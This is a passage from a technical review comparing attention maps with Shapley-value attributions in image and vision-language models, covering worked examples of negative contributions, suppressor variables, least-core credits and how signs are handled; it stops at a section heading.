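The software repeatedly splits image regions in half and estimates each half's effect by averaging two cases, one with the other half present and one with it missing. When the splitting stops, every pixel in a region gets an equal share of that region's effect. Because the computation needed rises about fourfold with each level, the software always splits the region with the highest total value next, until it reaches its computation limit. Regions with negative totals are split last, so the finished map may show evidence against a class in less detail than evidence for it.

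The result also depends on how the pixels are grouped. The SHAP package's Partition Explainer cuts the image into rectangles, while Rashid and colleagues merge neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The two hierarchies gave different maps for the same image and model. Readers can miss this dependence because Rashid and colleagues call their Owen values simply "Shapley values".

Zhou and colleagues group segments that receive similar model scores. They argue that ordinary Shapley values can be near zero for every pixel in an object even when the object as a whole matters. This can happen when a large effect is spread over so many pixels that each value is tiny. Their condition, read literally, is that no pixel ever changes the score, which cannot be true of an object that matters because adding all its pixels one by one would then leave the score unchanged.

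In tests on ResNet-50, O-Shap matched object outlines better than ordinary SHAP (an overlap score of 0.34 against 0.28) but did worse on a bounding-box measure (0.47 against 0.61). Both measures compare a map with the object's location, so neither can show whether the model used that area.

### Attention as a game

Some researchers have tried to connect attention maps with Shapley attributions by finding a game whose Shapley values come from attention. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed that raw attention weights cannot normally be Shapley values, but argued in the same paper that attention flow can be. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema had proposed alongside rollout, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest amount that can flow through the network.

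Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game in which the players are tokens from a single layer and a group's payoff is the flow through its members. They calculate the flow once for the whole network, so blocking a token removes exactly its outflow, whichever other tokens are present. That outflow is therefore the token's Shapley value.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) disputes the proof because tokens in one layer can compete for capacity in later layers. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, so the amount one adds depends on whether the other is present. Fixing the flow in advance does not fully solve this, since the algorithm could assign all 0.5 to one token and nothing to the other, identical token, whereas Shapley values would give them 0.25 each.

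Metzger and colleagues repair the argument by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values only "trivially". Any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

Covert and colleagues make a related objection to the original version, that attention flow treats each token's influence as strictly additive and so cannot represent interactions between features. The payoff is also the total flow into the class token rather than the class score. Because the attention weights leading into that token always sum to 1, the total flow cannot exceed 1, whether the model's score for "dog" is high or low.

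Eggen and colleagues instead built value functions from attention weights. They used the same products of attention weights and positive gradients as the simpler Chefer method, but averaged them over both heads and layers to get a single table. They then defined a group's payoff in three ways:

- **Class-token version:** add up the entries from the class token to the group's members. As with the frozen weights described earlier, the Shapley values only rescale the entries.
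- **Mutual version:** for each pair in the group, add the entries in both directions. A short formula gives the exact values.
- **Maximum version:** for each pair, use only the larger of the two entries.

The formula for the mutual version should also work for the maximum, because the larger entry in each pair is a fixed number once the model has run. Eggen and colleagues, however, say that the maximum rules out a similar shortcut, and they sample subsets for longer texts.

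The equivalence results therefore show only that attention can produce Shapley values when the payoff itself consists of attention. They do not show that a patch with a high value changes the class score, because none of these games involves running the model without the patch. In tests on text classifiers, Eggen and colleagues found that methods based on removing words performed consistently well, while those using attention alone were notably weaker. The class-token version with gradients performed about as well as SHAP, even though its Shapley step only rescaled the numbers.

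## Why a strongly attended region can contribute little or negatively

A patch's effect on a class score depends not only on its attention weight but also on the information it holds, how later layers use that information, and the rest of the image. This is easiest to see in attention pooling, where a single averaging step comes between the patches and the score.

### A model with one attention step

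Suppose the classifier after the pooling step is linear: it multiplies each number in the averaged features by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Scoring the average then gives the same result as scoring each patch separately and averaging the scores. If $s_i$ is the score of patch $i$ on its own and $a_i$ is its attention weight, the model's score is

$$z = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

Each patch adds $a_i s_i$ to this sum, which is its additive contribution. Since $a_i$ cannot be negative, the sign comes entirely from $s_i$.

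The additive contribution leaves the other patches' weights as they were. If a researcher removes patch $i$ before the softmax, however, the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1 again. Each of them becomes larger by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$, so the new score is $(z - a_i s_i)/(1 - a_i)$. Subtracting this from the original score gives the effect of having the patch present:

$$z - \frac{z - a_i s_i}{1 - a_i} = \frac{a_i\,(s_i - z)}{1 - a_i}$$

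A patch therefore lowers the score whenever $s_i$ is below $z$, even if $s_i$ is positive, just as a mark of 70 lowers an average of 80. Attention determines only the size of the effect, through the factor $a_i/(1-a_i)$, which is about 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1.5 for 0.6 and 9 for 0.9. Strong attention magnifies negative effects as much as positive ones.

In this example, three patches have the weights and scores below. The model's score is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Shapley values use the same rule for removing patches and an empty-set score of 0, a choice that affects the results.

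| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Own score | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Additive contribution | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Effect of presence in the full image | 0.51 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Shapley value | 1.296 | 0.064 | −0.561 |

Patch 2 has twice the attention weight of patch 1 but only about a twentieth of its Shapley value, because patch 2's large effects nearly cancel when averaged over the six possible orders. It raises the score by 0.5 when it comes first and by 1.29 when it joins patch 3, which scores −1 alone. It lowers the score by 1 when it joins patch 1 and by 0.45 when it comes last. Patch 3 has the least attention, but its Shapley value is almost nine times as large as patch 2's in absolute terms.

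Patch 2's Shapley value would become negative if its own score fell from 0.5 to below about 0.42. At a score of 0.2, its Shapley value would be −0.17, although its own score would still be positive and its attention weight still the highest.

These calculations assume that removing one patch does not change the features of the others. This assumption holds if the model processes each patch separately before pooling, but not if convolutional filters or earlier attention steps mix information between patches.

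Training can increase a model's attention to patches that lower the score of a class. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives a learning rule in which training moves attention away from positions whose values are worse than the attention-weighted average and towards those whose values are better. Better values are those that reduce the training error, and they don't always raise the score of a particular class. When a scan is benign, a patch that lowers the "malignant" score reduces the error, so training can increase attention to it. A strongly attended patch with a negative contribution to "malignant" can therefore be part of a correct prediction.

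### The same difference in a small transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out related formulas for a text classifier with one attention layer. For a single head, the gradient of the score $f$ with respect to token $t$'s input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Bigl(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Bigr) W_k^\top q$$

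Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $v_t$ the value vector, $q$ the class token's query and $W_\ell$ the final linear layer. $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing the information the class token receives from token $t$. The second is the effect of changing how much attention token $t$ gets, which matters only if $v_t$ differs from the attention-weighted average of the value vectors.

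Both terms are proportional to the attention weight, which helps explain why attention and gradient scores can correlate in such a model. The final layer can still make the effect negative or cancel it.

Lopardo and colleagues also derived an approximation for LIME, which here masks words instead of image parts. For one head, a word's score is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t})$$

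where $h$ marks the replacement token. The score is near zero if the replacement contributes about as much as the original word, however strongly the model attends to that word. In one example from a sentiment classifier, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while all the gradient methods and LIME disagreed. The formulas do not apply exactly to deep transformers, because the model has only one layer and no skip connections.

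### Value vectors and skip connections

In a full transformer, a head's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors (after one more learned matrix), so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates the reverse with an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 produces a vector of length 2, twice as long as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 produces.

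*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured these lengths in BERT, a text transformer, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, lengths typically varied by about 22% of their average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The largest discrepancies involved a separator token that marks the end of a passage. It often received a lot of attention, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its attention weights were highest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it added little information. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Vector length therefore matters most for tokens that receive a lot of attention but supply little content. A 22% variation in length would usually adjust an attention ranking rather than reverse it.

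Heads may attend to tokens with very short value vectors because attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token contains useful information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, explains that when most of the attention goes to these tokens, the attention step produces almost no output, and the skip connection carries the current token's representation forward nearly unchanged.

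Skip connections can also leave a strongly attended patch with little influence in less extreme cases, because attention weights do not measure how large the attention step's output is compared with the token's existing content. If the class token already supports a "dog" logit of 5 and a patch adds 0.08, the patch has little influence even if its attention weight is 0.8.

A vector's effect on a class depends on its direction as well as its length. A long vector can point in a direction that does not affect the classification head's output, or in one that lowers the class's logit.

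### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes into the attending token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic separated these two parts of attention in language models. Their paper, *HeadVis*, presented a tool for examining individual heads and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5.

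One attention head responds to rhyme. At the word "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem. The rhyme determined where the head attended, but its output carried the information that a line break should come next. A map of its attention would show only the position of the earlier line break.

Another head often attended to the item that did not belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. It would be a mistake to read that attention as support for the claim that the city is in that country. The researchers say they only partly understand this head, and its attention pattern alone does not determine how it affects the model's output.

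These findings are about text. Vision transformers also separate queries and keys from values, so the same kind of discrepancy could occur in them, but the study does not show how often it does.

### Information from other patches

Earlier layers mix information between patches, so a later layer's attention map shows which tokens the layer takes information from, but not which patches that information originally came from. A removal test deletes a patch's pixels, so the information in them doesn't reach any token.

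Suppose patch A shows a dog's face and patch B shows grass. In an early layer, B's token picks up information about the face. In the last layer, the class token gives B a weight of 0.9 and A a weight of 0.05. Removing A would eliminate the information from both tokens. Removing B might change little, because the class token could still get the information directly from A. A could then have a high Shapley value and B one close to zero, the reverse of the attention ranking. The bright background patches that Jiang and colleagues studied are a related case because their tokens hold information about the whole image.

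Luger and colleagues traced an example of this in text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity into the token for "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head was responding to a relationship between countries, but an attention map would highlight a word unrelated to either.

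### Later layers and redundant patches

The small network that follows each attention step can turn strong evidence for one feature into evidence against a class. Imagine a model that recognises wolves. Patches of fur write a value of 3 into the class token, and a patch showing a collar writes a separate value of 1. A later layer then computes the "wolf" score as

$$\max(0,\ \text{fur} - 2 \times \text{collar})$$

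The score is 3 with only the fur, 0 with only the collar, 1 with both, and 0 with neither. The fur's Shapley value is therefore 2, and the collar's is −1. The collar's attention weight could still be higher than the fur's, because the collar's contribution turns negative after the attention step.

These small networks contribute much of the output in some vision–language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far the correct answer's score was ahead of its closest rival's from layer to layer in three such models. At each model's peak layer, the small networks accounted for between 47.6% and 82.1% of the growth in this lead. An attention map leaves out this contribution.

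Gradients can capture some of what happens after an attention step, and combining layers can capture some of the mixing between tokens. Consistent with this, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that both additions made attention-based maps match the effects of removing pixels more closely.

A patch can also have a small Shapley value because other patches contain the same evidence. In the pooling model, if all three patches have an own score of 1, the average is 1 whenever at least one patch is present. With an empty-set score of 0, each patch gets a Shapley value of 1/3, even if their attention weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With 20 such patches, each would get only 0.05, although together they account for the entire score.

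This kind of redundancy may partly explain the results of Mann and colleagues' masking test. Hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. So the attended patches mattered, but the models could still answer many questions without them. Other patches may have contained the same evidence, or the models may have answered some questions from the wording alone.

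### Attending to the right evidence and answering wrongly

Vision–language models allow a different kind of test, because people can mark the part of an image that contains the answer to a question. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dataset with this region boxed in each image. They compared attention inside and outside the boxes at every layer, separately for questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly.

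The deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the model answered correctly or not. Across six models, with attention averaged over the later half of the layers, a random evidence patch ranked above a random other patch 66% to 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the earlier half, the range was 51% to 73%. Liu and colleagues showed the comparison between right and wrong answers as curves but did not calculate what share of the errors had well-placed attention.

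They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the questions again. Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the models had found the evidence but failed to use it fully. But for four of the models, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because of memory problems. The results for those four show that highlighting the region helped, but not that the models had attended to it themselves. The other four models used their own maps and improved by an average of 5.5 points. The new prompt also included an instruction to concentrate on the highlighted region, which could account for some of the gain.

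*Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models that read long passages as images of text. Attention to the relevant words rose sharply in the middle and later layers even when the model answered wrongly, although in some models it was slightly lower than for correct answers.

In a test of 1,000 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, Zeng and colleagues enlarged the relevant words to 1.5 times their original size. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%, as 21.9% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. But larger letters are also easier to read, so the model may have originally attended to the right region and failed to make out the words, rather than failed to use information it already had.

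Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to separate these two kinds of error. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of a named object in each of 6,074 photographs. If a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they wanted to know whether its internal vectors encoded that the light was red.

The researchers converted the vectors for the object's patches into rankings of words at every layer and checked whether "red" ranked above other colours. A simple classifier combined the results across layers. A second classifier used attention to estimate whether the model had located the object. An error counted as a failure to use evidence only if both classifiers gave a positive result.

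| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the evidence present | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy of the combined classifiers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The lower bounds allow for classifier errors, but they assume that the classifiers label evidence as missing at least as often when the model truly lacks it as when visual noise partly hides the object. Even if the estimates are right, a classifier may extract information that the model's later layers cannot use.

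None of these studies calculated Shapley values. When a model answered wrongly, the attended evidence may still have raised the correct answer's score, but by less than other information raised another answer's. The studies do show that a model can attend strongly to the right place without the information there determining its answer.

Veikherman and colleagues also increased attention to the object by adding 2 to its raw attention scores in every layer, which multiplies its share relative to everything else by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifiers had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. Attention therefore had a causal effect on the answers, but about three-quarters of the errors in which the evidence had been found remained.

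## What a negative contribution means

A negative contribution is a Shapley value below zero. It means that showing the part instead of its replacement lowers the chosen score, on average over all the orders in which the parts can be added.

A part can have a negative Shapley value even if removing it from the full image would lower the score. Suppose one of three parts lowers the score by 4 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second or third. Its Shapley value is (−4 + 1 + 1)/3, or about −0.67, but removing it from the full image would lower the score by 1.

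Sampling noise can also produce negative values. If a part's true value is zero, roughly half of its estimates will be negative, so a small negative estimate means little without a measure of its error.

### Evidence for another class

The simplest cause of a negative contribution is that the part of the image supports a rival class. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the zebra can lower the "elephant" score.

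Negative values can also fall on the labelled object. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes features that two classes share but that point more strongly to one of them. Grey fur, for example, might appear on both huskies and wolves, but more often on wolves. In a photograph of a husky, the fur could then have a negative value for "husky". A negative patch on the animal therefore doesn't prove that the attribution is faulty.

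### The replacement

A Shapley value measures a part's effect relative to its replacement, so a different replacement can reverse the value's sign. In the earlier attention-pooling example, patch 2 had the most attention and a Shapley value of +0.064, with an empty-set score of 0. Suppose the empty-set score were 1 and all other scores stayed the same. Each patch comes first in a third of the orders, and in those orders it would add 1 point less. Every Shapley value would therefore fall by 0.333, and patch 2's would become −0.269. With 196 patches, each value would fall by only 0.005, but typical values are also smaller, so signs could still change.

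A new replacement usually changes the scores of partly visible images as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. If the replacement for each input is 0, the two inputs get 1/2 each. If the replacements are 1 and 0, the first input equals its replacement, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Replacements of 2 and 0 would give −1/2 and 3/2, even though the function and the input are still the same.

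*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports a function containing the term $-4.52x_8$, where $x_8$ was 0. Masking $x_8$ by replacing it with its average gave it a large Shapley value. The paper calls this value incorrect because the term contributes nothing, but the value correctly measures how the output changes when $x_8$ is 0 instead of its average. Its sign depends on whether that average is above or below zero.

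Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some versions of the Shapley value give non-zero values to features the model never uses. This can happen when software fills in missing parts based on the visible ones, much as the sky could get a positive value in the earlier parachute example. The value can be negative if the visible part leads the software to fill in content that lowers the score.

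### The chosen output

A patch can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose the "dog" and "wolf" logits are both 2, so each class has a probability of 0.5. A patch then raises "dog" to 3 and "wolf" to 4. The patch's effect is +1 on the "dog" logit, about −0.23 on the "dog" probability, and −1 on the "dog" logit minus the "wolf" logit.

Cai and colleagues call such a patch a weak positive contributor. If it changes the logit of class $y$ by $\Delta_y$, the probability of $y$ falls whenever

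$$\exp(\Delta_y) < \sum_{k \neq y} q_k \exp(\Delta_k)$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ before the patch arrives, given that the answer is not $y$. In the example, $\exp(1)$ is about 2.7 and $\exp(2)$ is about 7.4.

The sign can change even with only two classes, where the probability always rises with the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favor of a class). *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes such disagreements between log-odds, probabilities and yes-or-no decisions. A small invented case shows how they arise:

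| Parts present | none | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

On the log-odds scale, A lowers the score by 1 when it comes first and raises it by 2 when it joins B, so its Shapley value is +0.5. On the probability scale, the same two effects are −0.231 and +0.016, so its Shapley value is −0.108. The gain is so small on this scale because the probability is already close to 1 with B present.

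### Effects that change sign with context

In that example, A's effect also depends on whether B is present. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies regions that raise a class's score when little else is visible but lower it when strong evidence for the class is already visible. It defines a contextual distractor as a region that lowers the class's logit when added to the rest of the image, even if the predicted label stays the same.

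A region that lowers the score of the full image can still have a positive Shapley value, because the Shapley value averages the region's effect over every possible number of other regions present, with equal weight for each number. Suppose there are four other regions, and adding this one changes the score by an average of 3 when none of them is present, 2 when one is, 1 when two are, 0 when three are, and −1 when all four are. Its Shapley value is the mean of these five effects, +1, although it lowers the score of the full image by 1.

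As a complement to the Shapley value, Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, another way to divide up the score. With all scores measured relative to the empty-set score, it looks for credits $x_i$ that add up to the full score and satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \geq v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every subset } S$$

with $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. No group of parts may get much less credit than the score it would reach on its own. If $D$ is the distractor and $C$ is the rest of the image, then $C$ must get at least $v(C) - \varepsilon$. This leaves $D$ with at most $v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$, which is its effect in the full image plus $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 in the example above, the region's credit could be no higher than −0.5.

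*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors add 5 points each. The group earns a bonus of 60 points if all four useful players are present without either distractor. All six players score 50, whereas the useful four alone score 100.

Each distractor nevertheless has a Shapley value of +3. It adds 5 points in every order and removes the bonus in only one order in 30, which lowers its average by 2 points. The least core gives the two distractors a total of −20 but does not determine how to split it. Two standard rules for choosing a solution gave −10 to each, while a solver without such a rule gave +5 to one and −25 to the other. The sign of a single player's least-core value can therefore depend on the solver.

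Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on images by adding a red marker as an artificial cue. They put the marker in every dog image, 30% of cat images and no bird images, and trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to distinguish the three animals. For each model, they selected 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the "cat" logit in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. For the transformer, the marker's average effects in these two groups of contexts were +0.92 and −1.33.

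They then compared the values of the patches that the marker covered. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.220 with Shapley values and 0.041 with the least core. For ViT-B/16, the averages were 0.419 and −0.221, so the two methods gave opposite signs.

Giving more weight to larger contexts reduced the difference. In one test on the transformer, the researchers treated the marker as a single player and averaged its effect over random contexts. The marker's value was 1.74 above its least-core value when each other patch had a 20% chance of being visible, and 0.09 below it when the chance was 80%.

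For natural photographs, they started with image features that most human annotators had judged were not part of the labelled object. They divided each image into 49 patches and filled any removed patches with an average colour. They kept regions whose average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. The controls were random regions of similar size that also affected the score but whose effect did not reverse in this way.

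| Model | Regions | Mean Shapley total | Mean least-core total | Regions where Shapley was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 with sign reversal | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 random | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 with sign reversal | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 random | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already contained strong evidence lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still had a Shapley total of 3.60, compared with 0.85 for the least core.

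The controls show that a region can be influential without its Shapley value exceeding its least-core value. But the researchers selected the main group for its sign reversal, so the results do not show how common regions with this reversal are. They also caution that they selected the two groups by different procedures, so the reversal alone may not explain the difference between them.

On natural photographs, the least core gave the distractors less credit, but still a positive amount on average. This may be because the researchers could check only a random sample of subsets, each containing about half of the patches. Such a sample would almost never include the whole image without the distractor, which is the subset that limits the distractor's credit most directly. Kera and colleagues found in small games that sampling made harmful players harder to identify, even when useful players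 remained easy to find. For a single region, it is much simpler to remove the region from the full image and report the effect alongside its Shapley value.

### Suppressor variables

A part can have a negative value because the model uses it to cancel noise in another part. Statisticians call such a part a suppressor variable. It has no relationship with the correct answer, but including it improves the prediction.

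Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs. The correct answer $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first input is the answer plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $z$, but the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. If the replacement for each input is its average, 0, the Shapley values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$:

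| Answer $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model output | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The answer and the output are the same in both rows, but the signs of the Shapley values are reversed. In the second row, the only informative input has the negative value.

Wilming and colleagues also derived a formula for noise that is only partly shared between the two inputs. The suppressor's Shapley value is then

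$$\phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of that noise, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value is negative whenever $c$ and $x_2$ have the same sign.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the labelled one as possible suppressors in images. For example, a lesion might look bright only because the whole scan is bright. A model could correct for this by subtracting the brightness of nearby healthy tissue. In an unusually bright scan, the healthy tissue would then contribute negatively to "malignant", even though the model would be less accurate without it.

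Haufe and colleagues argue that experts cannot check a model just by asking whether its important regions are related to the disease, because a sound model may also need unrelated regions. They see this as a failure of the attribution methods. However, the Shapley values in the table describe the model correctly, since changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. They do not show that $x_2$ carries information about the answer.

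A suppressor's Shapley value also depends on the value function. When Wilming and colleagues filled in the missing input based on the visible one, the suppressor's value was still generally nonzero. It was zero when they measured how much each input contributed to the model's fit across the whole dataset, but that measure does not explain individual predictions. Their example is linear, and they do not expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the answer.

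*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that aims to reduce the influence of suppressors in more complex models. It starts from a simple linear approximation of the model, which can come from KernelSHAP, and transforms the approximation's weights. PatternLocal made fewer false attributions than other methods on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

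### Keeping the sign in transformer maps

Most attention-based maps have no negative values, or discard them. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced BiCAM, which keeps them. For each patch $i$ and class $c$, it calculates

$$M_i = \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \alpha_{h,i}^{(l)} \left( v_{h,i}^{(l)} \cdot w_{c,h}^{(l)} \right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the class token's attention weight for the patch in head $h$ of layer $l$, $v$ is the patch's value vector, and $w$ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the head's output. The sum covers the last two-thirds of the layers. As in attention pooling, the attention weight affects only the size of each term, and the patch's content determines the sign.

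In photographs of several objects, BiCAM's negative values should fall on the objects that compete with the chosen class. Su and Luo measured how well the maps overlapped with the objects' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the VOC dataset, the overlap was 0.37 between positive values and the chosen object, and 0.26 between negative values and the other objects. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the figures were 0.30 and 0.11, so the negative values located the other objects much less reliably.

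They also removed patches one at a time, once starting with the highest-ranked patch and once with the lowest-ranked. Their faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves. On ImageNet photographs, BiCAM scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for the next-best method, AG-CAM, and 0.269 for attention rollout. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM came entirely from removing the lowest-ranked patches first, which suggests the negative values helped identify patches the model could do without. On VOC and COCO images containing two classes, BiCAM did better in both orders.

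Su and Luo also used the balance of positive and negative values to detect adversarial images, which attackers have altered slightly to make a model fail. They divided the sum of the positive values by the total size of the negative ones. Three types of attack increased this ratio by an average of 0.61. The average detection score was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they define their measure as the change from the image's unaltered version, which a detector would not normally have. They also did not compare it with specialised detectors or test it against attackers who know about it.

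Su and Luo note that BiCAM's negative values show how the logit responds to very small changes, not what happens when a patch is absent. These values are therefore not Shapley values. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the amount of perturbation affects the gradient's sign in integrated gradients, so a negative sign need not reflect a negative contribution.

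Using the sign can help or hurt, depending on the purpose. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared two versions of a gradient method, one that weighted features by the size of their gradients and one that also used the gradients' signs. The signed version matched object outlines better, but the unsigned version did better in every test of fidelity to the model and was up to 2.1 times better when features were removed.

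### Setting negative values to zero

Some researchers consider negative values unreliable, so they discard them. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. After hearing "the boy will eat", for example, people tend to look at a cake before the speaker mentions it. The researchers set negative attributions to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1.

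They tested four ways of handling negative values, using 18 images and four versions of CLIP. The expected preference appeared in all four versions when they set negative values to zero, in three when they shifted the scores so that the lowest was zero, in two when they used a softmax, and in none when they used the raw scores. They concluded that negative values were unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task.

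The raw scores may have failed because of their scale rather than their signs. The test measured the difference between the expected object's score and the average of the others. Adding the same amount to every score does not change that difference, so the shifted scores could do better only if they were also rescaled. The test also measured agreement with human gaze, so it could not show whether the negative values described CLIP correctly.

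### Absolute, positive or negative values

Attention weights have no sign, so anyone comparing them with Shapley values must decide what to do with the negative ones. The decision can determine the result, as this invented example with four patches shows:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Rank correlation with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
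| Signed Shapley value | −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Absolute value | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Positive values only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Size of negative values only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

With absolute values, the comparison tests whether attention is highest where the image affects the score most, in either direction. The agreement here is perfect, although the most attended patch lowers the score. With signed values, the comparison tests whether attention increases with support for the class, and here it does not. Keeping only the positive values sets patch 1 to zero, the same value as patch 4, which has no effect on the score. Keeping only the negative values tests whether attention increases with evidence against the class.

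The choice can also change how well an attribution method appears to work. In a test called ROAR, researchers remove the highest-ranked features from the images, retrain the model and measure how far its accuracy falls. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features, three attribution methods did worse than random removal. Features with large negative values had stayed in the images, and the retrained models could learn from them. Ranking by absolute value removes those features too, and in one example it reduced accuracy to 6% below the result for random removal.

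When researchers add patch values to get a value for a region, positive and negative values cancel unless the researchers take absolute values first. Taking absolute values also makes noise look like importance. For example, estimates of +0.1 and −0.1 average to 0, but their absolute values average 0.1.

Min-max scaling, which is common for attention maps, is a problem for signed values because it moves the zero point. If a map runs from −3 to 2, a patch with no effect moves to 0.6 on the new scale from 0 to 1. Su and Luo scaled BiCAM's ImageNet maps this way and kept everything above 0.5. The resulting regions covered 93% of the labelled object on average, but only 59% of their area lay on it, compared with 83% for AG-CAM.

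## How closely the two kinds of map agree when compared directly

Most direct comparisons of attention with Shapley values come from text models. For images, researchers have more often compared each kind of map with something else, such as an object's outline. How closely the two kinds of map agree depends on how researchers define agreement.

### Three measures that can conflict

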